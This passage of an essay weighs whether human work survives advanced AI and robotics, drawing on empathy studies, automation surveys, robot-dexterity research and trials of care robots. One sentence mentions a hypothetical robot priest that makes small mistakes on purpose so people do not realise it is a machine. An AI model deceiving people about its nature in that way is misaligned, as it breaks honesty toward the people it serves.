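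An unlimited tail is implausible if taken literally. Korinek and Suh point out that the brain has finite computing power, which suggests that the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity. New occupations don't obviously avoid this limit, because a new job can consist of old tasks in a new order. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, involves deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, cite a finding that 63.5% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940, but this doesn't show that the tasks in those jobs were new.

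The maximum could still be far away, or very expensive to reach. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if a machine costs $1 billion for work that a person could do for $1,000, and its cost halves every two years, it will match the person's price in about 40 years. Besides the limits of computing, clumsy robot hands could also keep a task with people, even if it takes little thought. The argument from complexity is therefore a better reason to think some work might stay with people for decades than to think it would stay forever.

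Even an endless supply of tasks that machines can't yet do might not protect wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their slowest scenario, wages peak after about ten years because the shortage limits investment in machines. But they also find that if AI automates research, better technology can raise wages again even after they collapse.

Another argument that people will keep some work relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even if its partner makes everything more efficiently. By the same reasoning, people would still have something worth doing even if machines were better at every task. Korinek and Juelfs reply that trade theory takes the supply of workers as given and doesn't address whether their wages cover the cost of staying alive.

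### Services that depend on who provides them

Even if machines could do everything, people might still want a human priest, judge or lawmaker. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people hire humans to do just because they are human. These jobs survive only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine has a better record, and can afford to pay. There must also be enough of these jobs, or competition for them could push wages below subsistence.

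The sociologist Allison Pugh gives a reason why the preference for people in some jobs might last, rather than fade as the word "nostalgic" suggests. For her book *The Last Human Job* (2024), she interviewed and observed therapists, doctors, teachers, chaplains and others. She calls what they do "connective labor", which means trying to understand another person and conveying that understanding so that the person feels seen. On her account, this is part of how teaching or treatment works. For example, a pupil may work harder for a teacher who has noticed what the pupil finds difficult. Pugh also warns that employers are already making this work fit scripts, checklists and short appointments, which makes it easier to automate.

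The claim may be that a machine can't understand the pupil well enough, which is a question of ability that better AI could settle. Or it may be that the pupil doesn't care about being understood by a machine, however accurately. In that case improving the machine wouldn't help, because the service she wants includes a person.

A friend's visit is the clearest example. No machine or other person can provide it, so it isn't evidence about the limits of AI. The person receiving the visit has defined it so that only one person can supply it, much as a collector might want a painting by a particular artist. Such visits fall under the exception that Grace and colleagues made for jury members. But human company could still be a weak link in economic output, even if a machine offered equally good conversation.

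### The same message from a person or a machine

Psychologists have tested whether people value a reply more when they believe a human wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies, described in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, in which 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies. According to Hebrew University's notice of the same title (2025), participants rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them.

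In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), the lower ratings of AI replies seemed to come from participants' doubts about whether the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. This fits Pugh's account, as do the interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), in which almost all participants described a chatbot's empathy as a simulation. But one of them said that people can half-persuade themselves it is real, which makes it a little more comforting.

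Festor and colleagues found much less resistance to AI in their own experiment. They took 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and had 641 participants rate five each on a five-point scale. Some participants believed that people had written all the advice, some believed that AI had, and some received no information about who wrote it. AI-written advice averaged 4.02 and human-written advice 3.58, and the label had no statistically significant effect. Correctly labeled AI advice scored 3.91, still higher than the 3.64 for correctly labeled human advice.

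The difference may arise because participants in the breakup experiment judged advice for an imaginary situation, so they could concentrate on the wording. Someone who has just described their own trouble may care more about who is listening. Festor and colleagues also selected the most human-sounding texts from a larger set, which may have helped the AI.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that participants rated an AI's support as better than a person's only if they had said beforehand that they would rather talk to an AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner, said which it was, and had the two spend five minutes exchanging messages about a recent emotional experience of the participant's. The human partners were strangers recruited for the study, so the result is weak evidence of how AI would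 compare with a friend or a trained counsellor.

### Jobs that Americans would not automate

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about automating whole occupations. Each person rated a sample from a list of 940, first considering AI as it is now and then imagining AI that does the job better than people and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

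Most of the resistance to automation, then, seems to concern how well AI performs. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits, on a scale from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the scores:

| Job | Repugnance (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Priests and other clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare staff | 5.86 |
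| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative law | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Filing clerks | 2.17 |

About 12% of the occupations were off-limits to AI for moral reasons. That figure is a share of occupations, not of workers or spending, so it doesn't measure how much of the economy would still depend on human work. Childcare worker and professional athlete each count as one occupation, although a country has many childcare workers and few professional athletes.

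Riley himself is cautious about how far such answers predict behaviour. In SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Shanghai university's repost of a Harvard article, he notes that the questions were hypothetical and that opinions could change once automation arrives. Respondents also didn't have to say whether they would accept the automation of their own jobs, so the survey could overstate how readily people will accept AI.

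It could also overstate how firmly people will refuse AI. People who object to replacing therapists can't stop others from talking to a chatbot, and Shi and colleagues cite a figure that about 25% of people already use AI for emotional support. Chatting with an AI about a bad day isn't marriage therapy, but a profession can lose customers to a cheap substitute even if most people would never have voted for the replacement.

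### Whether the preference would last

Friis and Riley told people that the imagined AI was cheaper, but their respondents were not spending any money. The closest these experiments come to measuring a sacrifice is waiting time. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants in the Rubin studies were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot could answer immediately. Waiting that long is a real sacrifice, but a small one if the matter isn't urgent.

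A large price gap between human and machine services could raise or lower the share of spending that goes to human services, depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two. Suppose a visit from a person costs 100 times as much as a visit from a machine, and people with equal numbers of both would value one more of either equally. At σ = 0.5, they buy one human visit for every ten machine visits and spend ten times as much on the human ones. At σ = 2, they buy one human visit for every 10,000 machine visits and spend a hundredth as much on the human ones. We can't tell from ratings of supportive messages which value of σ is closer to the truth. An experiment would have to vary the price and let people spend their own money.

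The distribution of income also affects the number of nostalgic jobs. If ordinary people own some of the machines, or receive a share of the output, they could buy a lot of one another's time. If a few owners receive nearly everything, the number of these jobs depends on how many human servants, teachers and companions those owners want.

The evidence that younger people are more willing to accept machines is weaker still. Festor and colleagues cite surveys finding that 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 regularly use AI as a conversation partner, and that a third of people in the United Kingdom have used it for emotional support. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they don't show a difference between generations. Even a clear difference might disappear as teenagers grow up.

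There is better evidence that preferences change with experience. Shi and colleagues found that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, including those who had asked for a person. They also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. A month is too short to show how far preferences would eventually shift, but the finding casts doubt on the assumption that today's preference for people will survive years of contact with AI.

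For some matters, many people may prefer a machine from the start. Before any conversation, participants in the Shi experiments expected a person to be more supportive than an AI (by 0.79 points on the rating scale), but also more judgmental (by 1.32 points) and worse at keeping secrets. A man who is ashamed of his debts might tell a chatbot first because it will not think less of him. He wants to avoid being seen by another person, which Pugh considers so valuable. For the same reason, people might prefer to be washed by a care robot or to admit fault in front of an AI mediator.

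Human providers face a further problem if customers can't tell whether they are dealing with a person. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that makes small mistakes on purpose so that nobody notices it is a robot. People can also lose their advantage when customers merely suspect that AI was involved. Workplace Insight reports that participants felt much less positive about a human reply when they suspected AI had helped to write it. If AI can write any message, a sincere letter may lose some of its value because the reader can't be sure a person wrote it. Meeting in person would then be worth more, at least until robots can pass for people.

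### Rules that require a person

Law or custom can reserve work for people even if a machine would do it better and the customer wouldn't mind. One reason is accountability. A judge can lose her post, a surgeon can lose his licence, and either can go to prison for a serious enough offence, but these punishments would have little effect on a machine.

A rule that someone must be accountable for work does not require a person to do it. A company can be liable for a faulty lift that no employee was operating, and one doctor could sign a thousand machine-made diagnoses a day. Korinek and Juelfs describe an economy in which somebody must press the machines' on-switch every morning. Human labour is essential there, but wages can still fall below subsistence because so little of it is needed. Requiring a human signature might have a similar effect. A rule that a human judge must hear every case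 from beginning to end would preserve much more work, because the number of judges would then limit the number of trials.

Rules that reserve work for humans can also change. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that AI judges might become more accurate and humane than human judges, as well as less biased and more consistent. Keeping human judges would then mean accepting avoidable mistakes, some of which put innocent people in prison. The repugnance score for administrative law judges suggests that many Americans would still object, but the people surveyed had not seen such a system when they answered.

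A government could go further and limit automation across the economy to protect wages. Korinek and Suh simulate this for a case where full automation would otherwise take 20 years. The government lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it, and wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost everything it could have produced.

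Such a policy would be hard to keep up if other countries did not follow it, for the same reason Binder doubted that a ban on robots would last. A country that insists on human steelworkers could soon fall behind a rival that does not in industrial and military strength. Reserving a few occupations, such as priest and judge, is much easier because it sacrifices little of that strength.

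## Whether robots can do factory, construction and repair work

Binder's growth calculations assume that robots can run factories, construct buildings and repair what breaks. If robots can do only part of this work, people must do the rest, and the supply of workers limits growth again.

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not yet very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI that controls them, as she does for the slow arrival of self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. The cause affects how long any delay in automating physical work would last. AI that had automated software research might quickly write better control software, but developing a better robot hand requires new materials, prototypes and months of wear tests.

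### Robots and hooks under human control

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, helps separate hardware problems from software problems. If the person can do a job through the robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only the software is missing. Binder uses this approach in a later part of his series. He cites a Wall Street Journal test of NEO, a humanoid made by 1X, in which an operator in a virtual-reality headset had the robot load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry.

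Humanoids do such chores slowly and clumsily, and Binder saw no demonstrations of digging or of work with power tools. He thinks this is because makers design them for homes, where safety matters more than strength. Industrial robot arms can already lift up to 2,300 kg.

A reader's comment on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* adds that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, so an AI that couldn't do at least as well would hardly be the product of an intelligence explosion. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks robots will need years of new control research after AGI arrives. But it doesn't show that AI could do jobs that people can't do by operating the robot, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how soon the robot will break.

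People who have lost their hands provide similar evidence. Some farm, weld and work in construction using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and gives almost no sense of touch. Binder concludes that intelligence can make up for a crude hand. It probably can for many tasks, though the wearer still senses force and keeps balance with the rest of the body.

### The work an industrial economy needs

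Binder listed the occupations that his self-expanding economy would need and used O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, to split them into tasks. He then weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

| Type of task | Share of the labour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary in an automated economy, or possible from a computer | Over half |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
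| Operating vehicles and machines such as cranes | 6% |

The computer work is mostly routine paperwork, data collection and coordination. For inspection, engineers could install sensors or send a drone. Vehicles and cranes are strong enough for their work, so automating them requires only sensors and a competent AI driver. Driverless trucks already haul ore in some mines.

About half of the work that needs movement and dexterity is in factories, 32% is outdoors and 18% is in maintenance and repair. Factory work is the easiest to automate because engineers can design the building around the robots. Companies have installed millions of industrial arms, but these mostly repeat programmed motions, and setting one up can cost several times as much as the arm. An AI that could detect a crooked part and adjust the arm's grip would remove much of that cost. Machines already do many jobs that seem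 to need fingers, such as starting a screw or taping a bundle, although a person usually loads them.

Construction is less predictable, but much of it is coarse, heavy work that machines already help with. Excavators level the site and pumps deliver the concrete, while people tie reinforcing bars, join pipes and bolt hanging beams into place. No robot on the market does these tasks. Binder thinks nobody has built one because no software could have run it, and he imagines boom lifts with robot arms in place of the basket. This is plausible, but he admits that he did not assess how hard each task would be.

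Repair is the hardest because every breakdown is different. The worker first has to find the fault, then reach it through a space designed for human arms. Binder expects AGI to be able to diagnose the fault. He is less sure about jobs done entirely by touch, such as tightening a fastener inside a cabinet or fitting a connector behind a flange. Cables are also difficult because it is hard to predict how they will bend. Workers still assemble most wiring harnesses by hand, and no machine routes a whole one.

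Engineers could avoid some of these jobs. Airlines and data centres already swap out failed modules and repair them on a bench, and new equipment could have connectors that a robot can reach. But an industrial explosion would have to start with the equipment we have now, so the most awkward repairs would come at the beginning.

Binder guesses that "a few percent" of tasks would defeat today's machines. Like Karnofsky's stubborn 1%, these tasks could limit growth, but that would take a while. If people had to do 3% of the labour, the workers who now do all of it could support an industrial economy about 33 times as large, which is five doublings. They would also have to be in the right places, like the worker at the Chilean mine Lee describes. Lee also mentions people who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables, and he thinks such jobs might require tens or even hundreds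 of millions of people. That would rule out self-sufficient AI, but it would not prevent an industrial explosion in a world with billions of workers.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, makes the best-known case against humanoid bodies. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that robot makers barely try to reproduce. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. A robot hand from the Chinese company Unitree has 94 touch sensors, according to Inference Magazine. Robot hands can also be weak. The Shadow hand, one of the most advanced, can carry 4 kg, while an average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand.

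Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled to turn it round, and took four times as long. Brooks sees this as proof of how much touch matters. She still lit the match, though, and a robot that took four times as long might be worth using if it was cheap and worked all night. But she could still feel forces through the rest of her hand, which most robots cannot do.

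Brooks's more original argument is that robots lack data on touch. Speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots learned from huge collections of examples, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound, pictures and text in a form that people could understand. Nobody has done this for touch. Figure and Tesla, which both make humanoids, have said that they will train them on video of people doing chores, but video doesn't record the forces that the person feels. Brooks concludes that humanoids will not replace manual workers within decades. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he also has long experience of what breaks in factories.

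The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. Binder accepts that robot hands are much worse than human ones but thinks factories can work around this, since a machine that hammers nails does not need to hold a hammer.

### How robots learn

Most recent progress comes from imitation. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, explains the method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. A person teleoperates a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and engineers train a neural network to copy the movements. The robot then has the same limits as the operator, who usually can't feel what the robot touches, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and can place things only to within perhaps one to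 three centimetres. So many robots fold towels partly because the task requires no more touch, dexterity or precision than this.

Newer systems start from a model that has already learned from text and images, so it can recognize a teapot before it learns to lift one. Engineers then train it on many robots and tasks at once. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model also learns from bad attempts. Each recording has labels for its speed, quality and any mistakes, so the model can learn what a clumsy attempt looks like without copying it. After training, the engineers ask for a fast attempt with no mistakes.

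In reinforcement learning, a robot practises by itself, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. It can become better than its human teachers this way, but every failure takes time and may break something. Practising in simulation is much faster and breaks nothing, but simulators are least accurate for soft materials and complicated contact, where robots most need the practice.

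### Results on household tasks

Running is easier for robots than using their hands. In August 2026, humanoids in Beijing beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record (Fortune, 2026). The faster one finished in 9.39 seconds, and both record-breakers then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*.

Holson's "Olympics" consisted of 15 chores, including using a key, spreading peanut butter and peeling an orange. He chose many of them because he thought they would need touch or finer control. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The robots have no force sensors. Their model estimates force from a camera near the fingers, which shows how the rubber on them bends and how far the bread sinks under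 the knife. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers.

This is real evidence against Brooks, but it doesn't show general dexterity. Holson awards a medal for one uncut video of a success, and allows the robot to take ten times as long as he did. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, after engineers had collected data for each task, usually less than nine hours' worth. A model without the earlier robot training failed every task. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the robot, in one case because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. Holson warned that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data.

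He has since set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, such as hammering in a nail, putting on a duvet cover and sorting a hand of cards. Some of the first tasks, such as peeling an orange without a tool, also remained undone.

The π0.7 model does better in unfamiliar places. Ai and colleagues gave it sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and report that it followed most of them. They also had it fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that had never been used for laundry. It completed about as much of the task as ten expert teleoperators did on their first attempt with the same arms, although the operators would presumably have improved with practice. The company ran these tests itself.

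Outside tests of π0.5, an older model from the company, were less impressive. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), it succeeded about 24% of the time on tasks it had not seen. On familiar tasks, its success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to zero for fitting a block onto a square peg. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks, it scored only 7%, even after training on that set. Cotra has also pointed to Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with small disturbances, but videos don't show how often the robots succeed.

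The RoboDojo figure comes from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which is mainly about GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that nobody had trained for these robots. It solved 82% of the RoboDojo tasks when it could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Without the demonstrations or extra steps, it solved about 16%. The researchers then connected it to eight real robots, gave it written instructions but no demonstrations, and usually allowed an hour for each attempt.

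| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Finding things while moving around on wheels | 9 of 23 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The failures resemble Binder's list of difficult tasks, with soft materials and precise contact near the bottom. They don't show whether software or hardware caused them. One robot arm failed to put a flower in a vase because its gripper hid the opening from the camera. A robot with two arms succeeded by moving its free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening. The extra view made up for the missing sense of touch, but getting it required a second arm.

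Other tests ran into problems with both software and hardware. Astra spent about 90% of its time thinking when it controlled a humanoid, and one attempt at moving an object took more than an hour. In a simulated kitchen that did not pause while it thought, it correctly decided to turn off the stove once an egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late and the egg burned. Faster models could fix this delay. Both of another robot's attempts to collect flowers ended when its torso overheated, and a stalled finger joint on a third robot reached 62 °C. The simulated scores leave out such hardware problems. Simulated robots can also retry without penalty, while a real robot that drops a part may not be able to pick it up again.

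### Durability and know-how

A robot with excellent hands could still be too expensive to keep running. Lee imagines one that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts, not just on its purchase price. A $13,500 robot that wore out for good after 40 hours would cost about $340 an hour, while one that lasted 10,000 hours would cost $1.35 an hour, before electricity and repairs.

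AI could help design better parts, but Inference Magazine argues that somebody would still have to test them. A simulation can suggest where to put the sensors in an artificial skin, but it is a poor substitute for testing how the skin holds up after a month of hard use. Better AI should reduce the number of such tests without eliminating them.

Reliability takes time too, which is one lesson Lee drew from the slow spread of delivery robots and robotaxis. He recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, a hundredfold reduction in errors. Holson similarly notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Factories may not need such high reliability. Binder argues that a process which works 99.9% of the time is fine if the AI recognises the exceptions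 and sends a robot to deal with them. This is reasonable only if the machine can stop safely, which a robot holding up a beam can't.

Lee's other concern is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take everyone else decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, since chips are in such demand that automating the work would be very profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning a job from the manuals and its own early mistakes.

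Lee's thought experiment is a serious problem for an AI population that must survive without humans. It is less of a problem for an industrial explosion, because workers would still be there to answer questions. Employers would have years to record what their workers do, though some workers might be reluctant to help.

### Humanoids built and sold

Companies have delivered far fewer humanoids than they have promised. Binder reports that Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025 and lists its G1 model at $13,500. 1X lists NEO at $20,000. Figure and 1X have opened factories with capacity for about 10,000 robots a year and say they plan to reach 100,000 within a few years. Tesla talks of making a million a year, but according to Binder it has yet to deliver the 10,000 it promised for 2025. Capacity and plans don't show how many robots have been sold, and even a sold robot may not be doing useful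 work, since the buyer may want it for research or for show.

Most of the robots that are already profitable to use don't look like people. Amazon alone has more than a million robots in its warehouses. Lee expects this to continue, because a simple machine bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid if a person brings it the parts. He thinks specialised robots could therefore spread quickly while people remained essential.

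For that reason, Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could fit machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would also like to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, but she cares less about whether the robots look human. She wants someone to count the people that chip factories, power stations and mines still need.

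## Whether machines can give physical care

Physical care involves the same unpredictable contact as repair work, but with a person who can feel pain, bruise and refuse. A factory can clamp a part so that it is always in the same position for a robot. Holding a frail person still in that way would be restraint, which good nursing homes try to avoid.

An hour of morning care for a woman with dementia might include eight kinds of task.

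| Task | What makes it hard for a machine |
|---|---|
| Noticing a change | The signs are small and differ from one person to the next |
| Gaining consent | A refusal may be a stiff arm or a turned head, not a word |
| Lifting | The body is heavy and soft, and its weight shifts as it moves |
| Washing | Skin is wet and fragile, and the person is naked |
| Feeding | The mouth moves, and food can go into the airway |
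| Toileting | It is urgent and private, and includes lifting, undressing and washing |
| Calming | The cause may be pain, a memory or the machine itself |
| Recording | Someone has to decide what matters |

Carers often do several of these at once. A carer washing the woman's back may notice that she has lost weight, and may ask about her son to keep her calm.

### Noticing and recording

Machines have made the most progress on tasks that need no contact. Financial News's *세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI* (2026), a Korean newspaper's report from a Tokyo care fair, describes an under-mattress sensor that tracks sleep and works with a detector for soiled nappies and a device that logs visits to the toilet. A start-up founded by University of Tsukuba researchers exhibited a small sensor worn on the neck. It picks up vibrations, and AI identifies the sound of swallowing. Food or saliva can enter the airway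 without obvious coughing and cause pneumonia, so the sensor may detect something that a carer watching the meal would miss. A specialist still reviews the sound and video and decides whether to change the food.

Sensors can also save carers time. ITmedia NEWS's *介護現場の人手不足を補う「ヒト型助手ロボット」 遠隔で利用者見守る最新テクノロジーも* (2026) describes a bed sensor that shows staff on a phone whether someone is sitting up, out of bed or missing, with a camera to check. Facilities that installed it reportedly halved their visits to rooms and had a fifth fewer falls. The article mentions no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Fewer visits also give carers fewer chances to notice things that sensors don't measure, such as a new bruise. Some people may prefer visits to a camera in their bedroom.

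All these machines detect and record without supervision, but a person has to respond.

### Lifting

Carers operate most of the lifting machines in use. Some are worn to support the carer's back, and others are small hoists on wheels. Moving someone without a carer at the controls is much harder. Miyake, Saito and colleagues (2024) give three reasons in *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention*: the robot has to apply the right force to the right part of the body, switch smoothly between actions that need different forces, and adapt when the person is not quite in the expected position.

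Dry-AIREC, a two-armed humanoid at Waseda University in Tokyo, slid a hand between the bed and a mannequin's back without pressing too hard, then helped raise the mannequin from lying down. It used impedance control, which makes an arm behave somewhat like a spring, so that it gives way when it meets resistance. The robot generated these movements itself.

A later paper, *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025), describes one model trained to do both repositioning and wiping. The researchers teleoperated Dry-AIREC through nine demonstrations of each task, three at each of three bed heights. It is encouraging that they used so little data, but the patient was again a mannequin. It was heavy and its weight shifted, but it was rigid and could not flinch.

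AIREC has also moved a living person. Reuters calls the 150 kg robot AI-driven, and its article *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) describes it putting one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder, and rolling him onto his side. Carers do this to change nappies or prevent bedsores. The man was a researcher playing a patient, according to a photo caption in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. He knew what was coming and could cooperate, which a frightened person with dementia might not do.

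In Tuoi Tre News's copy of the Reuters report, Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, says that humanoids "rarely come into direct contact with humans", and that contact raises problems of safety and of matching the robot's movements to each individual. Waseda University's *Human Assistance Group* lists transfers, standing up, changing position and putting on socks as current research topics.

### Why contact is dangerous

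To lift a person who weighs 60 kg, a robot must push upwards with a force of about 590 newtons. That force is harmless when spread along the back and thighs, but it could break a rib if concentrated there. A robot that only does light chores can be built too weak to cause this injury. The D1, a wheeled humanoid from the Japanese start-up Zeals, can lift at most 5 kg with each arm, according to Infobae's *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (2026). A lifting robot can't be that weak, so its safety depends on where it puts its hands and how quickly it senses a mistake. Switching it off during a lift may not help, because the person could be halfway out of bed.

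Small failure rates also add up. Suppose a resident needs eight lifts a day, or 2,920 a year, and each lift has the same chance *p* of causing an injury. The chance of at least one injury in a year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^2920.

| Injuries per lift | Yearly chance of injury for one resident | Expected injuries a year in a home with 30 such residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 9 |
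| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.09 |

A robot that lifts safely 99.99% of the time would therefore injure a quarter of these residents every year. A demonstration can't show whether a robot is better than that, since even a hundred perfect lifts would rule out only failure rates above about 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 lifts without an injury. One home with 30 such residents would take almost three and a half years to reach that number, while a hundred homes would take less than two weeks. But the first residents would have to accept the robot before anyone knew the risk. A carer could stand by during the trial, though the robot would then save little labour.

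Carers also drop and bruise people, and they hurt their own backs. A robot needs only to be safer than they are, so a fair trial would count injuries per lift for both. It would also have to consider simultaneous failures, since a faulty software update could affect every robot of the same model at once, while a tired carer might injure one resident.

### Washing and toileting

There has been less progress on washing and toileting, at least with robots that use hands. Dry-AIREC has learned a wiping motion, but Waseda University lists body cleaning, along with transfers and feeding, among its goals for AIREC by 2050. That date isn't a forecast, and it may be too cautious, since household robots have recently learned chores much faster than some roboticists expected.

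Special-purpose equipment avoids some of the problem. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) reports on a showcase in Seoul that included a capsule-style shower chair for bedridden patients, which reduces nurses' effort. A mobility robot could cross a 100-millimetre step while supporting someone on the way to the bathroom, and another device processed bodily waste automatically. These were exhibits rather than trials, and the shower chair still requires a nurse.

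Toileting is difficult to automate in pieces. Someone has to notice the need, get the person to the toilet, undress them, clean them, dress them and bring them back. If machines can do all of this except the cleaning, a carer still has to come, usually quickly. The share of the carer's time saved may therefore be much smaller than the share of steps machines perform.

### Feeding

Of the care tasks that involve touching a person, feeding is the one robots have come closest to doing alone with people who need the help. Obi, a table-top arm that scoops food from bowls and carries it to the user's mouth, is on sale. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) compares Obi's ordinary spoon with a new utensil based on kirigami, the craft of cutting and folding paper. The researchers tested the new utensil in two sessions with residents of The Virginia Home who need help eating. They used the first session to learn what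 would make it comfortable and brought a finished version to the second.

FEAST, a more advanced system, lets users say or type how they want the robot to behave, and a language model changes the robot's routine to match. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), FEAST's developers first asked 21 people with disabilities what they needed, then tested the robot with two users at home for five days. The paper also describes a test in which 11 older adults controlled Obi's arm by speech. It reports that real-world trials have had positive results for safety and comfort, but that cost, complexity and limited adaptability are obstacles.

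The hardest part of feeding someone may be knowing when they want the next bite. *WAFFLE* (2025) predicted this from a person's movements and sounds, recorded by wearable sensors that included a throat microphone. The FEAST robot picked up pieces of fruit by itself, waited for the prediction, found the person's mouth and stopped at a fixed distance outside it. The person presumably then leaned in for the food, which is safer than having a robot put a fork in their mouth.

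In an earlier phase of the study, participants accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths as it approached. The researchers then tried a revised version in the homes of two people with motor impairments. One used the robot's least assertive setting throughout, and the other used the most assertive.

The robot was autonomous during each bite, and it was tested with disabled people at home rather than on a mannequin in a laboratory. But only two people took part, and both had used FEAST before and could say what they wanted.

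### Refusal and distress

The FEAST users could decide how assertive the robot should be, but many people who need care can't, and somebody else would have to decide for the woman with dementia. When she grips the bed rail, she may be refusing to get up, or she may be afraid of falling and willing to try again in a minute. A robot that gives up too easily may leave her dirty or hungry, while one that persists too readily is using force on her. None of the feeding or repositioning studies above tested whether a machine can judge when to persist and when to stop.

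The problem is harder with infants. A robot would need little strength to lift a baby, but it would have to support the head and could injure the child with far less force. A baby also can't report that a strap pinched or that an arm hurts, and crying has many ordinary causes, so some injuries might go unnoticed. Parents and regulators would then underestimate the failure rate, which they need to know to judge safety. A robot that only fetched nappies or watched a cot, without handling the child, would avoid this difficulty.

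Companies offer companion robots to calm people. The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* describes a six-month study, launched in January 2026, of two small robots, Lovot and Kebbi, with about 70 older people in four centres. Lovot moves around by itself, recognises faces and makes baby-like noises. The operator said that in an informal trial the year before, people who never talked had begun to speak or sing to the robots within about a week of meeting them. This is promising, but it is the operator's impression, and novelty may explain some of the change. The formal study should provide better evidence.

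An 80-year-old participant with dementia said she liked talking to Lovot because it would not repeat what she told it. But the study collects data through cameras in the robots, so what she tells it may be less private than she thinks. She said she still preferred the company of other older people.

### Robots and staff in Japanese nursing homes

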